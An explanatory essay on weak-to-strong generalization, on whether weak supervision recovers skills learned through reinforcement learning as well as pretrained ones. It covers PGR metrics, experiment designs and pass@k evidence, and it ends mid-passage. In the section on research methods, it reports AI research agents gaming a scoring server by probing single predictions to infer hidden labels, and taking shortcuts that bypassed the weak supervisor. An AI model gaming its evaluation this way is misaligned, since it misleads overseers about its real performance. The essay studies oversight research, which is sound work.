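# Weak-to-strong recovery of skills learned through reinforcement learning, compared with skills from pretraining

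## Weak supervision of strong models, and the doubt about skills learned by reinforcement learning

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a strong AI model trained on the imperfect answers of a weaker one can outperform the weaker model. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023. They studied it as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expected to face later, when people would have to train AI systems whose work they could no longer check. Their explanation was that the strong model has already learned most or all of the task from the human-written text in its training data, so the weak model's answers only need to get it to apply what it learned.

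Models now also gain important skills through reinforcement learning, in which developers give them problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) credits this method with significant improvements in reasoning. A skill that a model works out for itself this way may never have appeared in its pretraining text. If weak supervision works only by drawing on that text, it may recover such a skill poorly, and experiments on models trained only on text would then be a poor guide to supervising stronger ones.

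### Three kinds of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next at each point. After each error, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. To predict well, the model has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of the reasoning that people write down. A skill the model has at this stage is a pretrained skill. Developers call the result a base model. It continues text fluently but does not readily follow instructions.

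Fine-tuning continues the training in the same way, but on a much smaller set of examples, each with the answer the developer wants. To get a model that sorts film reviews, a developer might supply a few thousand reviews marked positive or negative. With so little data, the developer is mostly relying on abilities the model already has.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on whether its final answers are correct, without giving it worked solutions to copy. Suppose a mathematics problem has the known answer 42. The model writes sixteen attempts, five of them end in 42, and the training step makes those five more probable and the other eleven less so. Because the intermediate steps aren't graded, nobody has to know a good method in advance, and the model could in principle arrive at one that no person ever wrote down. Researchers disagree about whether models do this or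 only become more reliable at what they learned in pretraining. In this comparison, an RL-built skill is one that the model has after RL but, by some stated test, did not have after pretraining.

Fine-tuning and RL both need a way to tell good output from bad. The standard method for turning a base model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's responses and training favours the kind they rate highly. This works when the raters can judge the responses. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the effect, gives the example of a future assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters could not tell whether the code did what the user asked or whether it was safe to run. Humans will be "weak supervisors" relative to such a model, according to OpenAI's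 announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

Ordinary machine learning offers little guidance here, because it normally relies on a labeller who is better at the task than the model in training. Ansh makes this point in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and adds that the difficulty grows with the model's ability. Outcome-based RL has the same problem, since somebody must still supply the correct answers, and Rahman and colleagues note that good reward signals become harder to construct as models improve. One response, called scalable oversight, is to strengthen the supervisor, for instance by having a second AI system point out flaws in the work. The other is to leave the supervisor weak and try to get the strong model to generalize well from flawed labels.

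### The OpenAI experiment

Nobody can yet run the most relevant experiment, in which people supervise a model that surpasses them at every task. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They took three steps for each task.

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on a separate set of examples became the weak labels.
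2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which stands for what the large model can do under perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

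If the supervisor scores 60% on a test and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers would score 60% and have a PGR of 0, and one that reached 90% would have a PGR of 1. The formula doesn't account for what the student could do before it was trained on weak labels. This matters when comparing two kinds of skill.

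The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The models were tested on three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects, all recast as two-way choices. In the chess task, the model had to give the first move in the solution to a puzzle. In the reward modelling task, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a human rater had preferred.

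Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap. On chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors and sometimes more than 40% when the two models were close in size, and recovery fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is sobering because judging responses is the task closest to the one human supervisors would face.

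A modified training objective, the confidence loss, did much better on language tasks. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's prediction towards the weak label. The confidence loss pulls it towards a blend:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Here α is a weight that rises to 0.75 for the largest students over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, the student's probability rounds up to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. This trains the student to keep its own answer where it is confident. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but results were slightly worse for smaller students. The rounding threshold also moves so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which is practical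 only when there are a few possible answers and their approximate frequencies are known. Long mathematical solutions do not meet these conditions, so the 80% figure does not carry over directly to skills learned through RL.

On chess, a chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next size up, improved the results for large students. On reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations without the ratings. This step and stopping training at the best moment together brought PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which a real weak supervisor would not have.

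The basic effect is robust. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment on openly available models, with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of eight billion, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where one was possible. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21, but the margin was too slim to rule out chance. The original results also gave little reason to expect a large benefit at that scale.

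### Elicitation, teaching and the two readings

It is surprising that this works, because the student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, errors included. With unlimited data, a student that did so would end with a PGR of 0. The experiments showed part of this failure. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the end of the first pass through the data, as the student started to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivially easy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR on the same tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

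So the effect depends on the truth being easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's errors. The proposed explanation is elicitation, meaning that training gets a model to use a skill it already has rather than teaching it a new one. On this account, a large pretrained model already represents something like "this answer is correct", and the weak labels agree with that concept often enough for the student to learn to use it, but the model has no existing concept that matches the supervisor's pattern of mistakes. In EleutherAI's probabilistic version of the same idea, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule, but the student starts with a much stronger prior for the true one.

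Two papers from 2026 tie the effect to pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two families of language models, and found that students began to surpass their supervisors only after enough pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account based on the same premise, that weak labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has. Neither paper shows that only pretraining can prepare a student in this way.

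On the optimistic view, weak supervision can elicit whatever a strong model knows, so today's results should carry over to superhuman models. This has considerable intuitive appeal. A model that can write complicated code should presumably also have a good idea of whether the code does what the user wanted, and the supervisor only has to indicate that it wants that judgement. It should make no difference where the model got the knowledge. A defender of this view could even expect skills learned through RL to be easier to elicit, since training has repeatedly rewarded the model for using them.

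On the pessimistic reading, weak supervision draws out only what pretraining on human text made familiar. The labels in these experiments were for concepts people have often written about, such as "true" or "expresses a positive opinion". People won't have written about a concept that only a superhuman model has. If such a model were trained on human labels for that concept, it might instead learn the nearest familiar concept that fits them, which could well be "what a human would say here". Burns and colleagues acknowledge that future models will probably be excellent at predicting what humans say. The student models in their experiments, however, had no particular practice in predicting small models, and larger students, if anything, copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. The experiments may therefore have avoided the worst form of the imitation problem by accident.

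Related work gives some support for caution. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision against three realistic challenges, and found none that performed reliably on all three. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post by a co-author of the original paper, acknowledges that using the method on tasks nobody can evaluate involves a "leap of faith on generalization", which the co-author would rather not take.

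The headline results cannot show which of the two readings is correct. They cover only tasks that people perform and write about, so both readings predict that weak supervision should do reasonably well. The readings make different predictions only for skills that the student has but did not learn from human text.

### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues called this problem pretraining leakage. One of their datasets consists of simple science questions, and GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly contains very similar questions with answers. The student had in effect already seen people do the task well. A superhuman model may never have seen superhuman performance of the skills that matter, and may instead have acquired them through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of raw data without labels, or through reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest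 that such skills may be harder to elicit, so their own results may be too optimistic. They offer this as an intuition and do not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. One of their tasks is reward modelling, and developers later use reward models in reinforcement learning, but no student in the study had acquired its skill that way.

A reader raised a related objection in a forum discussion soon after the paper appeared. It concerned few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the question, without any training. The reader argued that if five examples already close most of the gap, the strong model hardly needs fine-tuning, and the weak supervisor is only drawing out knowledge the strong model already had.

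The paper's results partly support this objection. On seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well when prompted with five correctly labelled examples as when fully fine-tuned on many. When the five labels came from the weak supervisor, the largest students matched or beat students given plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally remained ahead. Prompting worked poorly for smaller students, so the objection is strongest for the models that produced the most impressive results. It does not refute weak-to-strong generalization, which was always meant to elicit skills the model already had. But it suggests that these skills were very easy to elicit, which makes them a poor test of whether weak supervision can elicit skills that are much harder to reach. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage inflates the results of prompting more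 than those of fine-tuning, but they left that conjecture for later work.

The researchers did run one experiment, on images, that leakage could not have affected. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that names the right category for 56.6% of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method that learns from images alone, without category labels. The researchers left each DINO network unchanged and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. They then tested the probe on another 10,000.

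| Student network | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this as a PGR of approximately 40% to 60%. The stronger network gained more points over AlexNet, 7.6 against 4.1, but has the lower PGR because it had a larger gap to recover.

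The result counts against the crudest form of the pessimistic reading, that weak labels can bring out a skill only if the student was already trained on examples of the task with answers, because DINO was trained without any answers. But the experiment covers only one of the two sources of latent skill that the paper names, and there are good reasons not to extend the result to RL.

The ImageNet categories are visible in the pictures. Dogs resemble one another and differ from lorries, so a method that learns to describe photographs well will tend to separate them, even without the label "dog". Self-supervision on images therefore led the network to distinctions that people also draw. Outcome-based RL has no comparable tendency, because it favours any sequence of steps that ends in a correct answer, even if a human labeller would not recognize the intermediate ideas.

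The DINO experiment also involves a different kind of skill. Its linear probe tests whether a category can be read from a frozen network, and it gives one label per image. Solving a hard mathematics problem takes a long series of choices, each dependent on the earlier ones. This creates two problems for weak supervision that the DINO experiment doesn't test. A supervisor that marks a finished solution right or wrong conveys very little about those choices, and one that writes out a flawed solution may lead the student to abandon a better method of its own.

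More recent work has achieved much higher PGR with the same type of student. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better weak-to-strong methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging chat responses. The Claude agents reached 0.97, and their best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues specify in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, so these figures too concern skills from pretraining. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal from the base model's own preferences between responses, and suspect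 that a better way of eliciting those preferences would have helped. Neither trial gave a student a new skill through reinforcement learning and then measured how much of it weak labels could recover.

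## How to measure recovery for the two kinds of skill

The comparison needs two PGRs, one for a pretrained skill and one for an RL-built skill, and a subtraction:

recovery difference = PGR for the pretrained skill − PGR for the RL-built skill

If weak labels recovered 0.7 of the gap for the pretrained skill and 0.4 for the RL-built skill, the difference would be 0.3.

For the pretrained skill, the supervisor, student and ceiling are the same as in the OpenAI experiment. For the RL-built skill, the student can be the large model from either before or after RL. Weak supervision has to build the skill in the earlier version but only has to draw it out of the later one, and a method could succeed at one and fail at the other.

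| Design | Student before weak supervision | Strong ceiling | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Base model, no RL | The same model after RL with correct answers | Whether weak supervision can build the skill |
| Elicitation | Model after RL, not yet showing the skill on the test task | The same model trained on correct labels for that task | Whether weak supervision can draw the skill out |
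| Matched | Two copies with equal skill, one taught by text and one by RL | Each copy trained on correct labels | Whether the origin of the skill affects recovery |

The weak supervisor is a less capable model in all three designs.

### Substituting weak supervision for the reward

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent for the substitution design. The weak supervisor was a small model already trained with RL on mathematics. It wrote a reasoning trace for each training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger model, which had not had RL, to reproduce those traces. The performance of a copy of the larger model trained with RL served as the ceiling. The paper calls its measure "reasoning gap recovered", but the formula is the same as for PGR.

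This design answers a useful practical question, since RL of this kind can take thousands of GPU-hours and imitating traces takes far fewer. It is less useful for deciding between the optimistic and pessimistic readings, because a high score has two explanations. The student may have learned a method from the traces, which came from a model trained with RL, or it may have acquired most of the skill in pretraining and needed the traces only to elicit it. In either case, weak supervision did not elicit an RL-built skill, because the student never had one. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that the supervisor's traces were too poor to teach from, which is little evidence about a model that already knows how to do the task.

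### Eliciting a skill the student already has

In the elicitation design, the experimenter trains the strong model with RL, confirms that it gained a skill it previously lacked, and only then fine-tunes it on weak labels. This design is closer to the situation that worries people, in which human supervisors would be trying to get a model that had become very capable through RL to use that capability the way they want.

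A model fresh from RL will normally use its new skill as soon as it sees a suitable problem, so it starts at or near the ceiling, leaving little or nothing to recover with weak labels. One way around this is to test a different use of the skill. For example, a model that learned to solve mathematics problems could be trained on weak labels of whether other people's solutions are correct. This resembles what human supervisors would need, but judging may be partly a separate skill from solving, so a poor result could mean that the student never learned to judge solutions.

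The other way to measure recovery is to hide the skill first. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) is the closest template. A password-locked model performs at full strength only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers fine-tuned locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, and then tested them without the password. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password, which served as the ceiling. The same procedure would work for a skill learned through RL. Its weakness is that a deliberately suppressed skill may be easier or harder to recover than one that a model has simply never applied to the task.

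### Matching two copies of one model

In both designs, the two skills can differ in more than their origin. A pretrained skill such as recognizing a positive film review and an RL-built skill such as solving competition mathematics also differ in difficulty, answer length and how much people have written about them. If weak labels recovered less of the mathematical skill, any of these differences could be the reason.

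The matched design removes most of these differences by using a single skill.

1. The experimenter chooses a skill that the pretraining text cannot contain.
2. One copy of a model learns it from written examples and another learns it through RL, until the two are equally accurate.
3. Both copies receive the same weak labels, and the experimenter measures each one's recovery against its own ceiling.

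Invented tasks make the first step possible. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes one that another team, also led by a researcher named Yuan, built from simple functions. The team first taught a model functions such as f and g individually, withholding the combination f(g(x)), and then used RL to teach it the combination. If f reversed a word and g doubled each of its letters, the model would know how to do both but would never have seen one applied to the result of the other. The combination is therefore RL-built by design, although the individual functions are not.

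The two copies have to be equally accurate on new cases as well as familiar ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies, which no model could have seen in pretraining. Models had to combine facts stored in their weights with new facts given in the prompt. Those trained directly on examples of the combined task scored 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but only 18% on new ones. RL closed that gap, provided the model had first mastered the two component skills separately. An experimenter who matched the copies only on familiar cases would therefore be comparing a real skill with something close to memorization, and the copy taught by text would do badly for that reason.

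Two copies of a model with the same test score may still not be equivalent. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task through RL and through supervised fine-tuning, and found that those trained with supervised fine-tuning had forgotten more of their earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far a model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the base model's. The two copies could therefore respond differently to weak labels because one had lost more of its general ability.

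*RL's Razor* also suggests a partial remedy. In that paper, a model fine-tuned on outputs distilled from its RL version forgot no more than it would have under RL. A matched experiment could teach the text copy from the RL copy's own solutions. But this would change the question, because the pessimistic reading is about ideas familiar from human writing, and solutions written by an RL-trained model may contain few of them. The experiment is therefore worth running twice, once with human-style explanations and once with the RL copy's solutions, to separate the effect of the training method from that of the content.

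The text copy's skill is also only a stand-in for a pretrained one, since it comes from a few thousand examples added at the end of training rather than from material spread throughout the pretraining data. Both copies will tend to use their skill unprompted, so the experimenter needs a password or a new task here as well.

### Measuring from the student's own starting point

Whichever design researchers choose, PGR alone is not a good enough measure, because it leaves out the student's untuned baseline.

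Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran into this problem in a related setting. They trained models on easy questions with correct labels, tested them on hard ones, and asked how much of the benefit of hard training data they had obtained. They measured progress from the score of the same model without any training, because in their experiments an untrained strong model could greatly outperform a trained weak one. The equivalent for weak supervision is:

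share of gain = (student − untuned baseline) / (strong ceiling − untuned baseline)

A share of 1 means weak labels helped as much as correct ones. A share of 0 means they didn't help, and a negative share means they did harm. The table shows both measures for four invented cases, with scores in per cent.

| Case | Weak supervisor | Untuned baseline | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR | Share of gain |
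|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training made the student worse | 40 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Training changed nothing | 40 | 75 | 75 | 80 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Supervisor almost at the ceiling | 78 | 60 | 79 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Student only matched its supervisor | 60 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 0.67 |

The harmful case has occurred in experiments. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, one student fell from 60.2% to 52.0% on a standard mathematics test but still recovered 41% of the gap by their measure. Burns and colleagues also found that, in chess, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The pretraining data included many chess games, so the models were already fairly good before fine-tuning.

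When training changes nothing, a high PGR only reflects that the student was already much better than its supervisor. This could easily distort the comparison between the two kinds of skill. Suppose the supervisor scores 40 and the ceiling is 80 for both skills. The student starts at 70 on the pretrained skill but at 20 on the RL-built skill, because in the substitution design it hasn't had the RL. Weak supervision then takes it halfway to the ceiling on each skill, to 75 and 50. The share of gain is 0.5 for both, but the PGRs are 0.88 and 0.25, which would look like strong support for the pessimistic reading.

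When the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling, PGR becomes unstable. In the table's example, one more correct answer in a hundred from the student would raise PGR from 0.5 to 1, and one fewer would lower it to 0. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* excluded four datasets because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to measure. If the supervisor scores above the ceiling, the denominator is negative and PGR is no longer meaningful. On a set of competition problems, Yuan and colleagues reported a PGR of 150% for a student that scored below both its supervisor and its ceiling.

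The last row shows a weakness in the share of gain. A student that starts low can make up two-thirds of the distance to the ceiling just by matching its supervisor, which is ordinary teaching rather than weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers should therefore report both numbers, since PGR shows whether the student surpassed its supervisor and the share of gain shows whether the training helped. The share of gain also becomes unstable when the untuned baseline is near the ceiling, as it will be in an elicitation experiment that has failed to hide the skill.

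The baseline depends on the prompt. A base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in a format that the grading program accepts. Weak labels that taught it only the format would then appear to have recovered a skill. Wen and colleagues, in their study of automated researchers, used a heavily optimized prompt for their untuned baseline, which is a sensible precaution for both kinds of skill.

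Dividing by the available room for improvement may still not make a low starting point comparable with a high one. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, addressed this problem when testing whether training especially helped with a type of problem the model was bad at. It also tracked another type with a similarly low starting score, and would attribute the effect to the model's particular weakness only if the first type improved more than the second. A comparison of pretrained and RL-built skills could use the same control by including a pretrained skill at which the student starts out poor. If weak labels recovered that skill as badly as the RL-built one, the low starting point would be a more likely explanation than RL.

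### How much the method matters

PGR depends at least as much on how researchers use the weak labels as on the skill, though people often treat it as a property of the skill. For example, the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues tried greatly raised recovery for their most unequal pair of models with the same weak labels.

Anthropic's April 2026 study, in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods, shows on a larger scale how much PGR can depend on the effort spent finding a method. On judging chat responses, the best human-tuned method reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents raised this to 0.97 with 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The supervisor was always Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student started every run with the same knowledge. If someone had used the human-tuned method for an RL-built skill and the agents' best method for a pretrained one, they could have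 found a difference of about 0.7 that came only from the difference in effort.

Some of the improvement may also have come from the way the agents received their scores. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task, but choosing the best of many scores also inflates honest results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up on a different set of problems, Chen, Wen and Kirchner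 point out that their best result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore biased upwards.

A method can also suit one kind of skill better than another. When Wen and colleagues transferred two of the agents' methods from chat to mathematics and code, the best one worked on both. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. They explain that it relied heavily on the student's own untuned judgements, which were much weaker on code. A method like this will do well where pretraining gave the student good judgement, and badly on a skill that the base model doesn't have. Using one method for both kinds of skill may therefore be unfair, and it would be better to try several on each and compare the best results.

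The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 found no significant gain. Anthropic's announcement says that the team tested the agents' most effective method, but the technical post by Wen and colleagues identifies it as the method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, not the one that had scored 0.97. The 0.78 method prompts the untuned student for its answer in several ways, estimates where the supervisor is likely to be wrong, and trains the student on the corrected labels. The trial therefore doesn't show that the 0.97 method fails on a production model, but it does show that a high PGR for one pair of models may not carry over to another, even on a similar task.

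The agents' shortcuts are especially concerning for RL-built skills. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor. On code, an agent ran the programs against tests and read off the results. Both shortcuts could produce a high PGR without using the weak labels or anything the student knew. Outcome-based RL needs answers that a program can check, so RL-built skills will tend to be in areas where such shortcuts exist. For this reason, Wen and colleagues searched for methods only on the chat task.

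### What to hold equal

A difference in PGR is evidence about the two kinds of skill only if tuning effort, supervisor accuracy and gap size are the same for both. Matching a single number is not enough to make any of these three equal.

- Equal tuning effort means the same number of methods, training runs and scored attempts, and the same access to correct labels. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues gained about 15 points of PGR just by using correct labels to decide when to stop training. The safest course is to settle every choice using weak labels and look at the correct ones once, at the end.
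- Equal supervisor accuracy has to include the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same error rate and found that PGR varied widely between them. Students could largely ignore random errors, but when the mistakes were all on the longest questions, they quickly learned to copy them.
- The overlap between the supervisor's mistakes and the student's should also be equal. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the more similar the two models were at the start, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. This affects even the matched design, where both copies get identical labels. A supervisor that learned from text may share more mistakes with the text copy than with the RL copy, which would make the RL-built skill look easier to recover. Repeating the experiment with a supervisor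 trained through RL would reveal this.
- Equal gap size means that the supervisor, the untuned student and the ceiling all have similar scores for both skills. The models should be of similar sizes too, because in the OpenAI experiment larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less of it on chess.
- The ceilings need comparable training. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward-modelling students an extra round of practice, they gave the ceiling model the same practice, so that the student's improvement would not count as recovery. An RL run that stops too early sets a low ceiling, and the student will seem to have recovered more than it has.
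- The supervision should take the same form. A full reasoning trace tells the student far more than a yes or no, so traces for one skill and yes-or-no labels for the other would not be a fair comparison.

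## Telling an RL-built skill from a pretrained one

All three designs for measuring recovery depend on knowing which skills came from RL, and a higher score after RL is not enough to identify them. A model that improves from 10% to 20% on competition mathematics may have learned new methods, or it may use methods it already knew more often. In the second case, an experiment meant to compare an RL-built skill with a pretrained one would be comparing two pretrained skills. Finding no difference in recovery would then not be evidence against the pessimistic reading.

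### The pass@k test

The usual test gives the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100 tries. Anyone who looked at a single answer would probably conclude that the problem was beyond it. But the chance of 256 failures in a row is 0.99^256, or about 8%, so the model has a 92% chance of at least one success. If RL later raised its accuracy on that problem to 80%, the training would have made a known solution more reliable.

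Researchers average this figure over a set of problems and compare the RL model with its base model as k grows. If RL only made existing solutions more likely, the RL model's lead should shrink, because the base model gets more chances to find the same solutions. A lead that persists at large k suggests that RL added something.

Failing k attempts in a row does not prove that a model lacks a skill, however large k is. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that 256 failures only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1.16%. This limit is roughly 3/k, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize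 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. In practice, "absent" therefore has to mean "too rare to find in k attempts", and calling a skill absent is meaningless without stating k.

RL also makes far more attempts across its training set than the test makes at each problem. Eight attempts at each of 2,000 training problems is 16,000 attempts per pass. If the base model solved each problem once in 1,000 tries, about 16 attempts would succeed, and training could start to reinforce them. A test with 256 attempts per problem would find no solution to most of these problems, so the skill would wrongly appear new.

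Pass@k can also credit a model with a skill it lacks, because some guesses are right by chance. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. If a question has only two possible answers, ten guesses will almost certainly include the right one. Pass@k is therefore useless for the language tasks in the original weak-to-strong experiments, which have two possible answers. It works well for programs that must pass a set of tests, and for mathematics if somebody checks the reasoning as well as the answer.

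### Evidence that RL makes existing solutions more likely

Yue and colleagues applied the test to several families of models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and the trend was much the same in the other two areas. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, longer training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while accuracy with 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

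The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. The test can also detect new skills, since a model trained on the reasoning traces of a much stronger one had a pass@k well above the base model's throughout. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern for RL on two smaller models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

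A more direct check is to give the base model problems that RL appears to have fixed. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, using 29 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base model got all 29 wrong when it always chose the most probable next word, and the RL model got them right. With 64 sampled attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. However, these problems were not hard for the base model, which was right on 23.5% of single attempts and solved 60% of the problems within four. The model also had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result shows little about problems at the edge of a stronger model's ability.

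The same study shows that learning a format can easily look like learning a skill. In a short RL run on another small model, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when the grader required answers in a set format, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when it accepted any format. Most of the apparent gain came from the model learning to present answers it could already work out. In another comparison, Du and colleagues put a few solved examples in the base model's prompt, which raised its GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached after RL. On MATH-500, a harder set, the examples recovered much less of the gain from RL, bringing the score to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL.

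Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the choices of token (a word or part of one) that account for RL's gain in accuracy. On 120 AIME problems, RL had raised a four-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers ran the base and RL models side by side on the same partial solution. They used the RL model's choice wherever the two models favoured different next tokens, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

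This is weaker evidence that the base model already had the skill than the 4% figure suggests. Solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the RL model chose roughly 250 tokens in each one, and each choice affected everything the base model wrote after it. The RL model also had to be available to make those choices.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the base model could get the same gain without that help. They used power sampling, which sharpens a model's preferences by raising each response's probability to the fourth power, so that a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. If RL only sharpened the base model's preferences, power sampling should have recovered the gain. It recovered between 18% and 27% of it on MATH-500, depending on the model, and brought no consistent improvement on the AIME problems. Making the base model start with "Alright", the RL model's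 usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain, but rules that inserted "Wait" at set points made results much worse. RL had evidently changed which choices the model made at particular points, and the base model's preferences were a poor guide to those choices.

Even so, the RL model's lead disappeared with enough attempts:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
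| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

A researcher who stopped at k = 64 would have seen a steady lead of more than eight points and might have concluded that RL had added a skill. Zhang and colleagues caution that pass@k at a finite k cannot identify every solution a model can produce.

### Evidence that RL can add skills

The clearest evidence comes from invented tasks, where researchers control what the model has seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran the combined-functions experiment mentioned earlier. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them names such as func_16, which don't reveal what the functions do. Once an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had learned each function singly, they trained it with RL on problems that combined two functions, with the definitions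 hidden. They tested it on problems using functions that had not appeared in the RL problems.

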